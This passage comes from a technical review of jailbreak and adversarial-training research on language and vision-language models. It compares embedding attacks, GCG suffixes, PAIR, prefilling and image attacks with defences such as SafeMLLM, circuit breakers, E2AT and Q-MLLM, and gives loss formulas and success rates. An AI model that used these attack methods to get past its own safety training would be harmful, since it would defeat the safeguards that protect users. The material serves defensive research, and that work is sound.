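A perplexity of 5 means that the language model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Random word fragments have a high perplexity. Schwinn and colleagues measured the perplexity of only the generated answer, leaving out the request, the attack vectors and the affirmative target. They compared answers to the same harmful requests with and without the attack.

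| Model | Perplexity under attack | Toxicity under attack | p-value for toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Lower | Higher | 6 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Llama Guard | Lower | Higher | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-7B | Lower, with the largest fall | Higher | 0.007 |
| Vicuna-7B | Lower | No significant change | 0.73 |

Perplexity fell on all four models, which surprised the authors, so by this measure the attack did not make the text less fluent. The paper shows the results as box plots without stating the averages. The p-values indicate that the increases in toxicity on the first three models were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure the size of those increases.

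Judged by the phrase search, individual attacks on Vicuna eventually succeeded on almost every request, but the toxicity of its answers, as scored by toxic-bert, hardly changed. Vicuna may have produced similar answers without the attack, or toxic-bert may have missed harmful answers written in neutral language. These two measures can't show which explanation is right.

On Llama 2, the embedding attack also produced more toxic answers than fine-tuning did. These answers were not necessarily more useful, because the fine-tuned model could have given the same information in a milder tone.

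All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because the model was given the opening of its answer. Schwinn and colleagues had it generate 100 tokens after the request, the attack vectors and the affirmative target. Supplying such an opening is itself an attack, called prefilling, which Beyer and colleagues tested. It could explain part of the rise in toxicity and the fall in perplexity. A test with the opening but no optimised vectors would show how much the vectors added.

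The 100-token limit also means that the measurements cover only the first few sentences of an answer. A model could start a plausible list of steps and then become incoherent.

Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks with a lower loss produced more toxic answers (those scoring above 0.1 for toxicity), at least for a universal attack on Llama 2. This supports using the affirmative target as an objective, but the loss is a poor guide to any single answer. Gupta and colleagues found that some effective soft prompts and GCG suffixes had a high loss because the models gave helpful and harmful answers that did not begin with the target wording. Keeping only the attacks with the lowest loss could therefore discard some of the best ones.

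### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Perplexity depends on how predictable the words are, and false statements can be as predictable as true ones. For example, the model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books normally named Harry's two best friends as Sarah and Tom. Under the attack, it named Ron and Hermione. Both answers are fluent, and only someone who knows the books can tell which is right.

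Fluent answers can also miss the request. In one of three harmful Llama 2 answers that Schwinn and colleagues print, the request is about killing someone but the answer is about fraud. In another, the request is to develop a harmful app, and the excerpt gives a name and a marketing description but no design or code. Both answers could pass a phrase search and have low perplexity, though a judge that compared the answer with the request should detect the first problem.

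Schwinn and colleagues chose these examples from answers with a toxicity above 0.1 and a perplexity below 0.5, so the examples are not a random sample of everything the attack produced. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the second figure is probably its logarithm. Schwinn and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for finding answers that are likely to be harmful. It is useful for that, but it would also keep fluent nonsense that contained offensive words.

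Some damaged text has low perplexity. If a model repeats one word many times, each repetition makes the next more predictable, so a check for unusually high perplexity would catch random fragments but could miss repeated words.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the affirmative target makes models invent more facts. Their Harry Potter test comes closest because its questions have known answers. When an attack produced the affirmative opening, the model answered correctly in 9.7% of attempts on average, compared with 3.6% for random sampling without an attack.

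The 9.7% figure shows how different an affirmative opening is from a correct answer, but it doesn't isolate the damage done by the attack, since the forgetting procedure may have removed some of the knowledge. This difference isn't visible in the cumulative rate, and someone who didn't know the answer would also have to work out which attempt to believe.

The scoring was also lenient. Schwinn and colleagues searched for a keyword, so a confused answer could count as correct. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gave an emoji, then claimed that the dog had other names in the second and third books, and only then gave the right name.

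### Does suppressing refusals produce nonsense?

Yin and colleagues claim that directly minimising the probability of a refusal can make a model produce meaningless text, but they report no experiment that tests this.

The paper's garbled answers, which could easily look like evidence for the claim, come from models that had already been trained with only the contrastive loss. The models gave these answers in response to harmful requests with optimised vectors. The answers were mostly disconnected word fragments, and elsewhere the paper mentions a model repeating the word "safe".

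The training had already changed these models' weights, and it used the contrastive loss instead of direct minimisation. The garbled answers therefore don't show what either kind of attack does to an undefended model.

Directly minimising the refusal's log-probability might do little harm at the weight of 0.1 that Yin and colleagues use for their second term. If the affirmative opening has a log-probability of −12, making it certain would lower the target loss by 12. To lower the total loss as much through the refusal alone, the attack would have to reduce the refusal's log-probability by 120. A larger weight or a longer attack would make nonsense more likely.

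To test the claim, researchers could attack one undefended model with the target loss alone, with the target loss plus a penalty on the refusal, and with the target loss plus the contrastive loss, using the same number of steps and the same starting vectors each time. They would also need to report garbled answers separately from refusals, because the yes-or-no judge would probably count both as "no". Otherwise, if the refusal penalty lowered the success rate, readers could not tell whether the model had refused or produced garbled answers.

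### Suffix words that end up in the answer

A text suffix can affect the content of the answer as well as whether the model complies, because the model may treat the suffix as part of the request. Yin and colleagues print GCG examples in which this seems to happen when LLaVA-13B and versions of it with extra safety training are given a request about breaking into a secure network.

For the original model, the suffix contains fragments of database code, and the answer is mainly about attacking databases. For one of the safety-trained versions, the suffix includes a man's first name, a number and a farm animal. In the answer, the man is a member of the hacking team and the victims are sheep. A third suffix contains the name of a style of music, which the answer describes as software that the reader must install.

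The first answer might still interest an attacker, since the suffix only narrowed the topic. The second is close to a comic story. A phrase search would count both as successes, and a more careful judge might also count the second if it contained some real steps. Yin and colleagues show only a few examples and do not count how often suffix words appear in answers.

AutoDAN's readable prompts can cause a similar problem. In one example, the prompt asks for the answer from the point of view of a fictional character, and the model invents a villain and describes what he would do. The framing helps avoid a refusal but also becomes part of the answer.

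An optimised vector could add a topic or a tone to the answer as a side effect, because image vectors affect the content without matching any word. This could happen even though an embedding attack has no stray words for the model to copy.

Several of the Harry Potter answers contain emoji and an oddly excited style. Schwinn and colleagues started their vectors from a row of exclamation marks, and the optimised vectors may have kept some of their meaning. This is only speculation, because the altered model also wrote strange text, including pieces of code, without an attack. Starting the same attack from different words would be a simple test.

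### The accuracy lost to a jailbreak

It is hard to measure how much an attack lowers the quality of a harmful answer. The judge would need expert knowledge of the subject, and a fair comparison requires the answer the same model would have given without its safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

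The study used three methods to produce the refusals. One was a system prompt that told the model not to discuss a subject, and another was fine-tuning on examples of refusals. The third kept the model's own safety training and reworded school maths problems so that they appeared harmful, for example by replacing fruit with bombs. To check that the rewording had not confused the model, the study included a second version with unicorns and other unusual but harmless objects.

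They call the relative loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions it did not refuse. A tax of zero means the jailbreak recovered the model's full ability.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on text tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The largest tax (the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost) in their main results was 91%, for PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request to another. Llama-3.1-70B originally answered 93.9% of problems correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so a tax of 91% would leave an accuracy of about 8%.

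When the researchers added an instruction that cancelled the system prompt's ban, the model answered as accurately as before, so the artificial refusals themselves did not cause the loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away also preserved most of the model's accuracy, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that jailbreaks which bypass safety training tend to reduce a model's capabilities. The results of Nikolić and colleagues support this tendency but also show that some attacks reduce capabilities very little.

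They found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax. To see why both numbers matter, suppose attack A always gets an answer but has a tax of 90%, while attack B gets an answer to only 40% of questions and has no tax. With the original accuracy of 93.9%, the shares of questions answered correctly are

$$\text{A: } 1.0 \times 0.939 \times 0.1 \approx 9\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 \times 0.939 \times 1.0 \approx 38\%$$

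Attack B is about four times as useful, although A would score far higher on an ordinary success rate. B's failures are also easier to deal with, because an attacker can recognize a refusal and try again but may not notice a wrong answer.

One of their examples shows how hard such an error can be to spot. The question, reworded to involve drug trafficking, asked how much more one worker had earned than another after 20 shipments. Under a many-shot jailbreak, the model gave a detailed explanation but divided the shipments wrongly between the worker's pay rates, so it answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge of fluency, toxicity or refusal would not have caught the mistake.

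The accuracy lost to jailbreaking did not consistently fall with model size or rise with the difficulty of the maths problems. On the most difficult problems, PAIR still removed more than 80% of Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy. The loss was smaller in a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, where the refusals came from the model's own safety training. PAIR and TAP, a related method, got it to answer over 99% of the reworded maths problems, and the largest drop in accuracy from any of the jailbreaks was 26%.

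Maths problems are an imperfect substitute for harmful requests, because a wrong number ruins a calculation, while instructions with one mistake may still help someone. The method also can't show whether a correct harmful answer would help an attacker more than an internet search would. But it measures correctness directly, which none of the judges described earlier can do reliably.

### Evidence on embedding attacks and VLMs

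Nikolić and colleagues tested attacks including GCG and AutoDAN, but no embedding attacks and no images. On GSM8K, GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. TAP was among the attacks that reduced accuracy most, so GCG presumably reduced it much less. TAP rewrites the prompt around the request, whereas GCG and embedding attacks only add to it, which is some reason to expect embedding attacks to reduce accuracy only slightly too.

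Free vectors can move the model further from ordinary input than any suffix can. In the Harry Potter test, the longest blocks of vectors recovered the fewest correct answers, although that test involved recovering forgotten knowledge, not overcoming refusals.

For VLMs, Gupta and colleagues scored how helpful answers were under text suffixes and under altered image vectors, while Geng and colleagues checked whether answers to their attack images were relevant. Neither team measured how much accuracy the model lost. None of these studies compares answer quality under an embedding attack, a text suffix and an adversarial image on the same VLM with the same requests and judge, so it is still unknown whether embedding attacks obtain better or worse answers than the other two attacks.

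Researchers could measure the quality of these answers with the method of Nikolić and colleagues. They could fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 to refuse maths questions, attack it in all three ways, and compare its accuracy with that of the original model. To test questions about photographs, they would need to change CoE-Attack, because its front block replaces the image.

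## Does training against embedding attacks protect a model?

SafeMLLM, the training method that includes CoE-Attack, made six VLMs from 2023 refuse almost every harmful request in tests with text suffixes and adversarial images. But Yin and colleagues did not test the trained models against an embedding attack, so their results don't show how well training on optimised vectors protects a model against other optimised vectors.

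### How SafeMLLM trains a model

In each of the 250 training rounds, CoE-Attack first optimises its two blocks of vectors around four harmful requests. Training then holds the blocks fixed and updates the model's weights so that the model learns to refuse those requests despite the vectors.

The second step changes the language model and the adapter (LLaVA's projector) but not the vision encoder. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that the model adds to them.

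The loss for this step is the attack's loss with the two responses swapped. If $P_M^h$ and $P_M^t$ are the finished blocks, $x_n$ is a request, $r_n$ its refusal and $c_n$ its affirmative opening, the two terms are

$$L_{def}^{target} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(r_n \mid P_M^h, x_n, P_M^t)$$

$$L_{def}^{contra} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big[\log p(r_n \mid P_M^h, x_n, P_M^t) - \log p(c_n \mid P_M^h, x_n, P_M^t)\big]$$

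and the defence loss is

$$L_{def} = L_{def}^{target} + \lambda \cdot L_{def}^{contra}$$

with $N = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the attack.

Suppose the attack has raised the opening's log-probability to −12 while the refusal's is −15. The target loss is 15 and the contrastive loss is about 3.05, for a total of 15.3. If training then moves the refusal's log-probability to −6 and the opening's to −30, the target loss falls to 6 and the contrastive loss falls almost to zero.

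A model could minimise this loss by refusing everything. Each round therefore also includes four ordinary questions $q_j$ about images $I_j$, with correct answers $y_j$, and adds a utility loss:

$$L_{utility} = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p(y_j \mid I_j, q_j)$$

The harmful requests come from a set of 100 and the ordinary questions from a set of 500. Over 250 rounds, each harmful request appears about ten times, with different vectors each time, and each ordinary question about twice.

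The harmful requests used in training all come with optimised vectors and no image, while the ordinary questions all come with an image and no optimised vectors, so the model could partly learn to refuse whenever it receives unusual vectors or no image. That can't be all it learns, because the trained models also refuse harmful requests that come with images. Still, adding harmless requests surrounded by optimised vectors to the training would have been useful.

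### Results against six attacks

Yin and colleagues compared SafeMLLM with three other defences. VLGuard fine-tunes a VLM on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers, without attacking the model during training. R2D2 and CAT are adversarial training methods for text-only models. R2D2 trains against token suffixes, and CAT against continuous perturbations. Yin and colleagues applied both methods to the language model alone, then reconnected it to the vision encoder and adapter.

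The table shows average success rates across the six VLMs, from the 2025 version of the paper. MM-SafetyBench, the last attack, pairs a harmless-looking question with a generated image that has the harmful keywords written on it.

| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.00% | 32.00% | 19.83% | 1.50% |
| Visual Adversarial Attack | 35.83% | 12.00% | 4.58% | 0.42% |
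| GCG | 59.00% | 23.17% | 9.67% | 0.00% |
| AutoDAN | 81.17% | 41.33% | 26.00% | 0.17% |
| FigStep | 35.00% | 26.00% | 18.67% | 0.00% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.46% | 11.42% | 7.92% | 0.10% |

The attackers in the first four rows had access to the trained model, so they could optimise against its new weights. Even so, ImgJP succeeded only nine times in 600 attempts against SafeMLLM, and six of those successes were on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

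CAT did better than R2D2 against all six attacks, including GCG, the kind of attack R2D2 trains against. This supports the idea that continuous perturbations make better training examples than token suffixes. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

On the two LLaVA models, CAT came close to SafeMLLM against the attacks that most resemble optimised vectors. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests after CAT and none after SafeMLLM, and ImgJP succeeded on 6.5% and 3%. The gap was larger against AutoDAN (29% after CAT and 0.5% after SafeMLLM) and FigStep (17% and 0%), which use readable text. Training with SafeMLLM evidently gives models a more general defence than ignoring strange vectors. However, SafeMLLM also trains the adapter and includes questions about images, advantages that CAT lacked in this comparison.

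VLGuard, which trains a model to refuse familiar kinds of harmful image, had the opposite pattern. On the two LLaVA models, it reduced FigStep's success rate to 2% or less and MM-SafetyBench's to zero, but it did much less against attacks that use gradients to optimise an input against the model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, GCG still succeeded on 26% of requests and ImgJP on 36%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates were 79% and 88%, higher than the 62% and 75% without a defence.

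The results changed when the paper appeared at CVPR 2026, if a third-party summary of the version by Yin and colleagues is accurate. It gives these averages:

| Attack | No defence | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 51.33% | 11.33% | 5.17% |
| GCG | 33.83% | 4.83% | 0.00% |
| AutoDAN | 66.67% | 22.33% | 1.33% |
| FigStep | 38.00% | 19.33% | 1.00% |

SafeMLLM is still the best of these defences in the summary's figures, but its lead over CAT against ImgJP is much smaller. ImgJP succeeded about twice as often after CAT as after SafeMLLM, compared with 13 times as often in the 2025 version. The summary still lists 6% and 0% for SafeMLLM on the two LLaVA models. If the average covers six models equally, ImgJP must have succeeded on about 6% of requests with the other four, compared with less than 1% in the 2025 version. The official abstract by Yin and colleagues gives no success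 rates, so it doesn't show which figures are right.

### Does the model still answer harmless questions?

A model that refuses everything would have a perfect record in those tests. Yin and colleagues therefore also used MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 ordinary questions about images, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These are the total scores in the 2025 version:

| Model | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
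|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 21.8 | 14.6 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 20.8 | 19.9 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29.8 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 27.8 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.0 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

SafeMLLM raised the score on five of the six models, though it probably didn't make them better at understanding images. Training on GPT-4's answers to the 500 ordinary questions may have taught some models to write better answers. On InstructBLIP-13B, the score for language generation rose from 10.4 to 26.1, while the score for reading text in images fell from 17.3 to 15.5.

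InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text fell further, from 22.6 to 13.5. FigStep relies on the model reading a request in a picture, so a model that reads badly is harder to attack this way, but also less useful. Poor reading can't explain the whole result, though, because FigStep also failed on both LLaVA models, whose reading scores did not fall.

The utility loss was essential for some models. Without it, InstructBLIP-13B's average score on 100 other image questions fell from 7.34 out of 10 to 1.97, and MiniGPT-4-13B's fell from 6.81 to 2.10. One model refused on safety grounds to say how many sinks there were in a bathroom. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29, but the summary of the CVPR version reports that the same model's MM-Vet score fell from 37.8 to 21.6 without the utility loss.

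These tests consist of everyday questions about pictures, so they don't show whether a trained model still answers questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to store poisonous cleaning products safely. They also don't include harmless text-only requests, even though every text-only request in the training data was harmful.

### Which parts of the training matter?

Yin and colleagues left out one part of the method at a time on the three 13B models and attacked the resulting models with ImgJP. They removed each loss term from both the attack and the defence.

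| Left out of training | MiniGPT-4-13B | InstructBLIP-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix vectors | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Suffix vectors | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Target losses | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Contrastive losses | 23% | 18% | 0% |

On InstructBLIP-13B, leaving out the prefix raised ImgJP's success rate to 23%, while leaving out the suffix raised it to only 1%. But ImgJP is an image attack whose vectors enter the model before the request, where the prefix was during training, so the test favours the prefix. GCG puts its tokens after the request, so attacking the same models with GCG might have made the suffix look more important.

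Training with only a suffix still gave a lot of protection. It reduced ImgJP's success rate from 85% to 23% on InstructBLIP-13B and from 65% to 5% on MiniGPT-4-13B. So training a model to refuse despite vectors in one position also makes it harder to attack from the other.

The contrastive losses have a larger effect than their small weight suggests. Without them, ImgJP succeeded on 23% of requests with MiniGPT-4-13B and 18% with InstructBLIP-13B, possibly because the target loss in the defence step makes a refusal more probable but does not directly compare it with the affirmative opening. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it removed the contrastive loss from both steps at once. The summary of the CVPR paper attributes the 23% to the defence step alone and another 8% to the attack step, but the 8% in the 2025 table belongs to the target losses, so the summary probably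 mixes up the rows.

After SafeMLLM training, almost no attack worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because its language model, Vicuna-1.5, had already received safety training. That earlier training was not enough by itself, since ImgJP succeeded on 59% of requests before SafeMLLM was applied, but it may have given SafeMLLM a better starting point.

### Would the trained models withstand a stronger embedding attack?

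None of the six attacks in the main tests writes vectors directly into the language model. The closest evidence on such attacks comes from the training itself. Yin and colleagues tracked response probabilities during CoE-Attack and found that refusals remained highly probable at the end of training despite the attack.

This shows that the models learned to resist the attack used in training, which had eight vectors in each block, 40 steps and a familiar set of requests. A real attacker could use longer blocks, run the optimisation for longer, start from different vectors or sample several answers. A good test would vary these settings on new requests and report the success rate after different numbers of steps, to show whether the training prevents embedding attacks or only slows them down. No independent group appears to have published such a test.

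The good results against GCG can't replace it, because GCG may fail to find suitable tokens even though suitable vectors exist.

ImgJP ran for only 100 steps, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues ran their image attacks for up to 500. A longer image attack might succeed more often against SafeMLLM.

Some defences appear robust because they make the gradients uninformative, without removing the weakness. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for SafeMLLM's robustness, since AutoDAN and FigStep don't use gradients and also failed against it. But free vectors can reach parts of the embedding space that neither of those attacks can.

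#### The precedent of circuit breakers

Other researchers had already overestimated a defence's robustness to embedding attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence for text-only models. It trains a model so that its internal representations change sharply when it begins to produce harmful content, which prevents it from continuing normally. The paper's tests included an embedding attack, which had low success rates.

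In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the attack was too weak, because attackers in other fields had always succeeded when they could change continuous inputs without limit. They repeated the test on the same two models with a different optimiser and different starting vectors, and then also allowed 20 answers per request.

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
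|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Changed optimiser and starting vectors | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

They made these changes without tuning any settings. They also read 20 of the answers that the judge had counted as harmful and found one that was harmless, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers counted as harmless, three were harmful. The judge therefore probably did not inflate the success rate.

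The 100% figure needs the same caution as other cumulative rates. Schwinn and Geisler also got 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so this measure can't show whether the defence made any difference. The middle row is more useful because it shows that the original test underestimated the attack by a factor of four or five, even without extra answers.

Schwinn and Geisler switched from ordinary gradient descent to signed steps because the original circuit breakers test was very sensitive to the learning rate. CoE-Attack, the attack in SafeMLLM's training, also appears to use ordinary gradient descent. If signed steps are more effective on VLMs too, SafeMLLM may have trained its models against a fairly weak version of the attack.

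The comparison between circuit breakers and SafeMLLM is limited because only SafeMLLM trains against optimised attacks. Schwinn and Geisler describe such adversarial training as one of the few defences that have proved reliable over the past decade. SafeMLLM is therefore likely to make embedding attacks harder, but much less likely to stop all of them, and a reported attack success rate near zero would need careful checking.

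For an open-weight model, this training helps against embedding attacks only if developers apply it before the first release. Anyone who can write vectors into a hardened copy of LLaVA-1.5 can also download the original and attack that. For a service that accepts only text and images, the results against GCG, AutoDAN and the image attacks matter more.

### Training against images, suffixes and inner layers

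*E2AT* (2025) trains against real images and text suffixes instead of replacing both with free vectors. The figures below come from its March 2025 text, which calls the method ProEAT. It first makes small changes to an image's pixels that move the projector's output $F_p$ as far as possible from its normal value, then trains the projector to undo the difference:

$$L_{projector} = \|F_p(x_{img}^{adv}) - F_p(x_{img})\|_2^2$$

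It then trains the projector and language model together to refuse harmful requests that come with an adversarial image and a suffix from 20 steps of GCG. Like SafeMLLM, it also trains on ordinary questions so that the model remains useful. It gives more weight to whichever of the two losses has recently been larger. For example, if the adversarial loss has averaged 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the adversarial loss gets 75% of the weight, subject to fixed limits.

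On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the weighted average success rate on JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of text and image jailbreaks, from 45.2% to 5.4%. With VLGuard, the rate was 11.2%. In a separate test, where attackers knew about the defence and could optimise against the trained model, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 8% and AutoDAN's from 100% to 8%. These tests did not include an embedding attack either.

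The paper did try an embedding attack in place of GCG during training, while keeping the adversarial images:

| Text attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary questions | FigStep | Images related to the request | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57.7% | 7% | 27% | 7% |
| Embedding attack | 54.1% | 41% | 0% | 12% |

This looks like evidence against training on free vectors, but it is weak because the results are inconsistent. The paper appears to test the same GCG-trained model twice, reporting 57.7% accuracy both times, but FigStep's success rate is 18% in the main results and 4% in the other test. For images related to the request, the success rate is 0% in the main results and 16% in the other test. A five-point difference in the weighted average could easily be noise.

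FigStep's 41% success rate is harder to dismiss, since its rate against the undefended model was only 36%. SafeMLLM reduced FigStep's success rate to zero on the same VLM, though that test used different requests and a different judge. Including an embedding attack in training evidently doesn't guarantee protection against FigStep, so the rest of the training must matter too.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs the model's inner layers, so it could in principle prepare a model for attacks that change its internal activations. SafeMLLM does not train against such attacks. Yin and colleagues compared the two methods only against ImgJP, where LAT did slightly worse. They did not test LAT against attacks on the inner layers, where it might have done better.

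### Defences in the vision encoder

SafeMLLM leaves the vision encoder unchanged and trains the language model to cope with whatever the encoder outputs. Another approach is to make the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial training of the complete VLM did not help in every case, but consistently improved robustness when it started from a robust encoder. The resulting models also produced much less toxic content under white-box image jailbreaks, although their training included no jailbreaks.

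*E2AT* seems to contradict this. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with an adversarially trained encoder on JailBreakV-28K and found almost no benefit, with a weighted attack success rate of 43.8% compared with 45.2% for the original model. But JailBreakV-28K consists mainly of text jailbreaks, and its image attacks show readable words or relevant pictures. An encoder that ignores small pixel changes should still pass a clearly written request to the language model.

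*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* concludes that the vulnerability to adversarial images spreads mainly through the vision encoder. This is a good reason to protect the encoder against image attacks, but protecting it doesn't help against an embedding attack, which never uses the encoder.

Q-MLLM, by Zhao and colleagues, has the same limitation. After the projector produces an image vector $h$, the model replaces it with the nearest entry $e_k$ from a learned list:

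$$\tilde{h} = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \|h - e_i\|_2^2$$

If the vector is one unit from the nearest entry and three units from the next, moving it by less than one unit doesn't change which entry is nearest. The language model therefore receives the same input, and the attacker's gradient is zero.

A second list represents the image as a whole and works as a filter. The researchers assign about 50 example images from each harmful category, and 500 neutral ones, to the entries of this list. If one harmful category dominates an entry, the model rejects any new image assigned to that entry.

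Zhao and colleagues report that Q-MLLM blocked an average of 98.4% of jailbreaks in tests with ImgJP, the Visual Adversarial Attack, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. It blocked 75.9% of attacks that simply used harmful images. All of these attacks rely on the image, and Q-MLLM's method of replacing image vectors does not defend against a text suffix.

A zero gradient doesn't always stop an attacker. Chameleon has a similar obstacle, and Rando and colleagues got past it on some requests by optimising images through a smooth approximation of it. Such attacks are a harder test of Q-MLLM than ImgJP in its usual form.

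### Defences that act while the model answers

Directional embedding smoothing works on the input vectors, so it could in principle interfere with an embedding attack. It adds random noise along the direction of each vector, which mainly changes the vector's length, and combines the model's predictions for several noisy copies of the input. An attack that depends on exact values may fail on most of the copies. But the noise isn't part of the model's weights, so an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. Smoothing is better suited to a hosted service, including one that accepts embeddings through vLLM.

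Other defences change the model's internal activations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) looks for internal channels that contribute to unsafe answers and suppresses them with a projection. Its experiments used more recent VLMs than SafeMLLM's did. On LLaVA-OneVision, from 2024, the attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K fell from 45.71% to 7.03%, compared with 10.37% for the best earlier method. On Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, the rate on MM-SafetyBench was 8.72%, compared with 15.57% for another defence.

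That paper also tested adversarial images with different limits on pixel changes, and the success rates stayed low. Circuit breakers, which also act on internal representations, had looked similarly strong until Schwinn and Geisler improved the embedding attack. Trying a similarly improved attack on Qwen2.5-VL would show whether suppressing a few internal channels still protects the model when the attacker can choose the input vectors freely.
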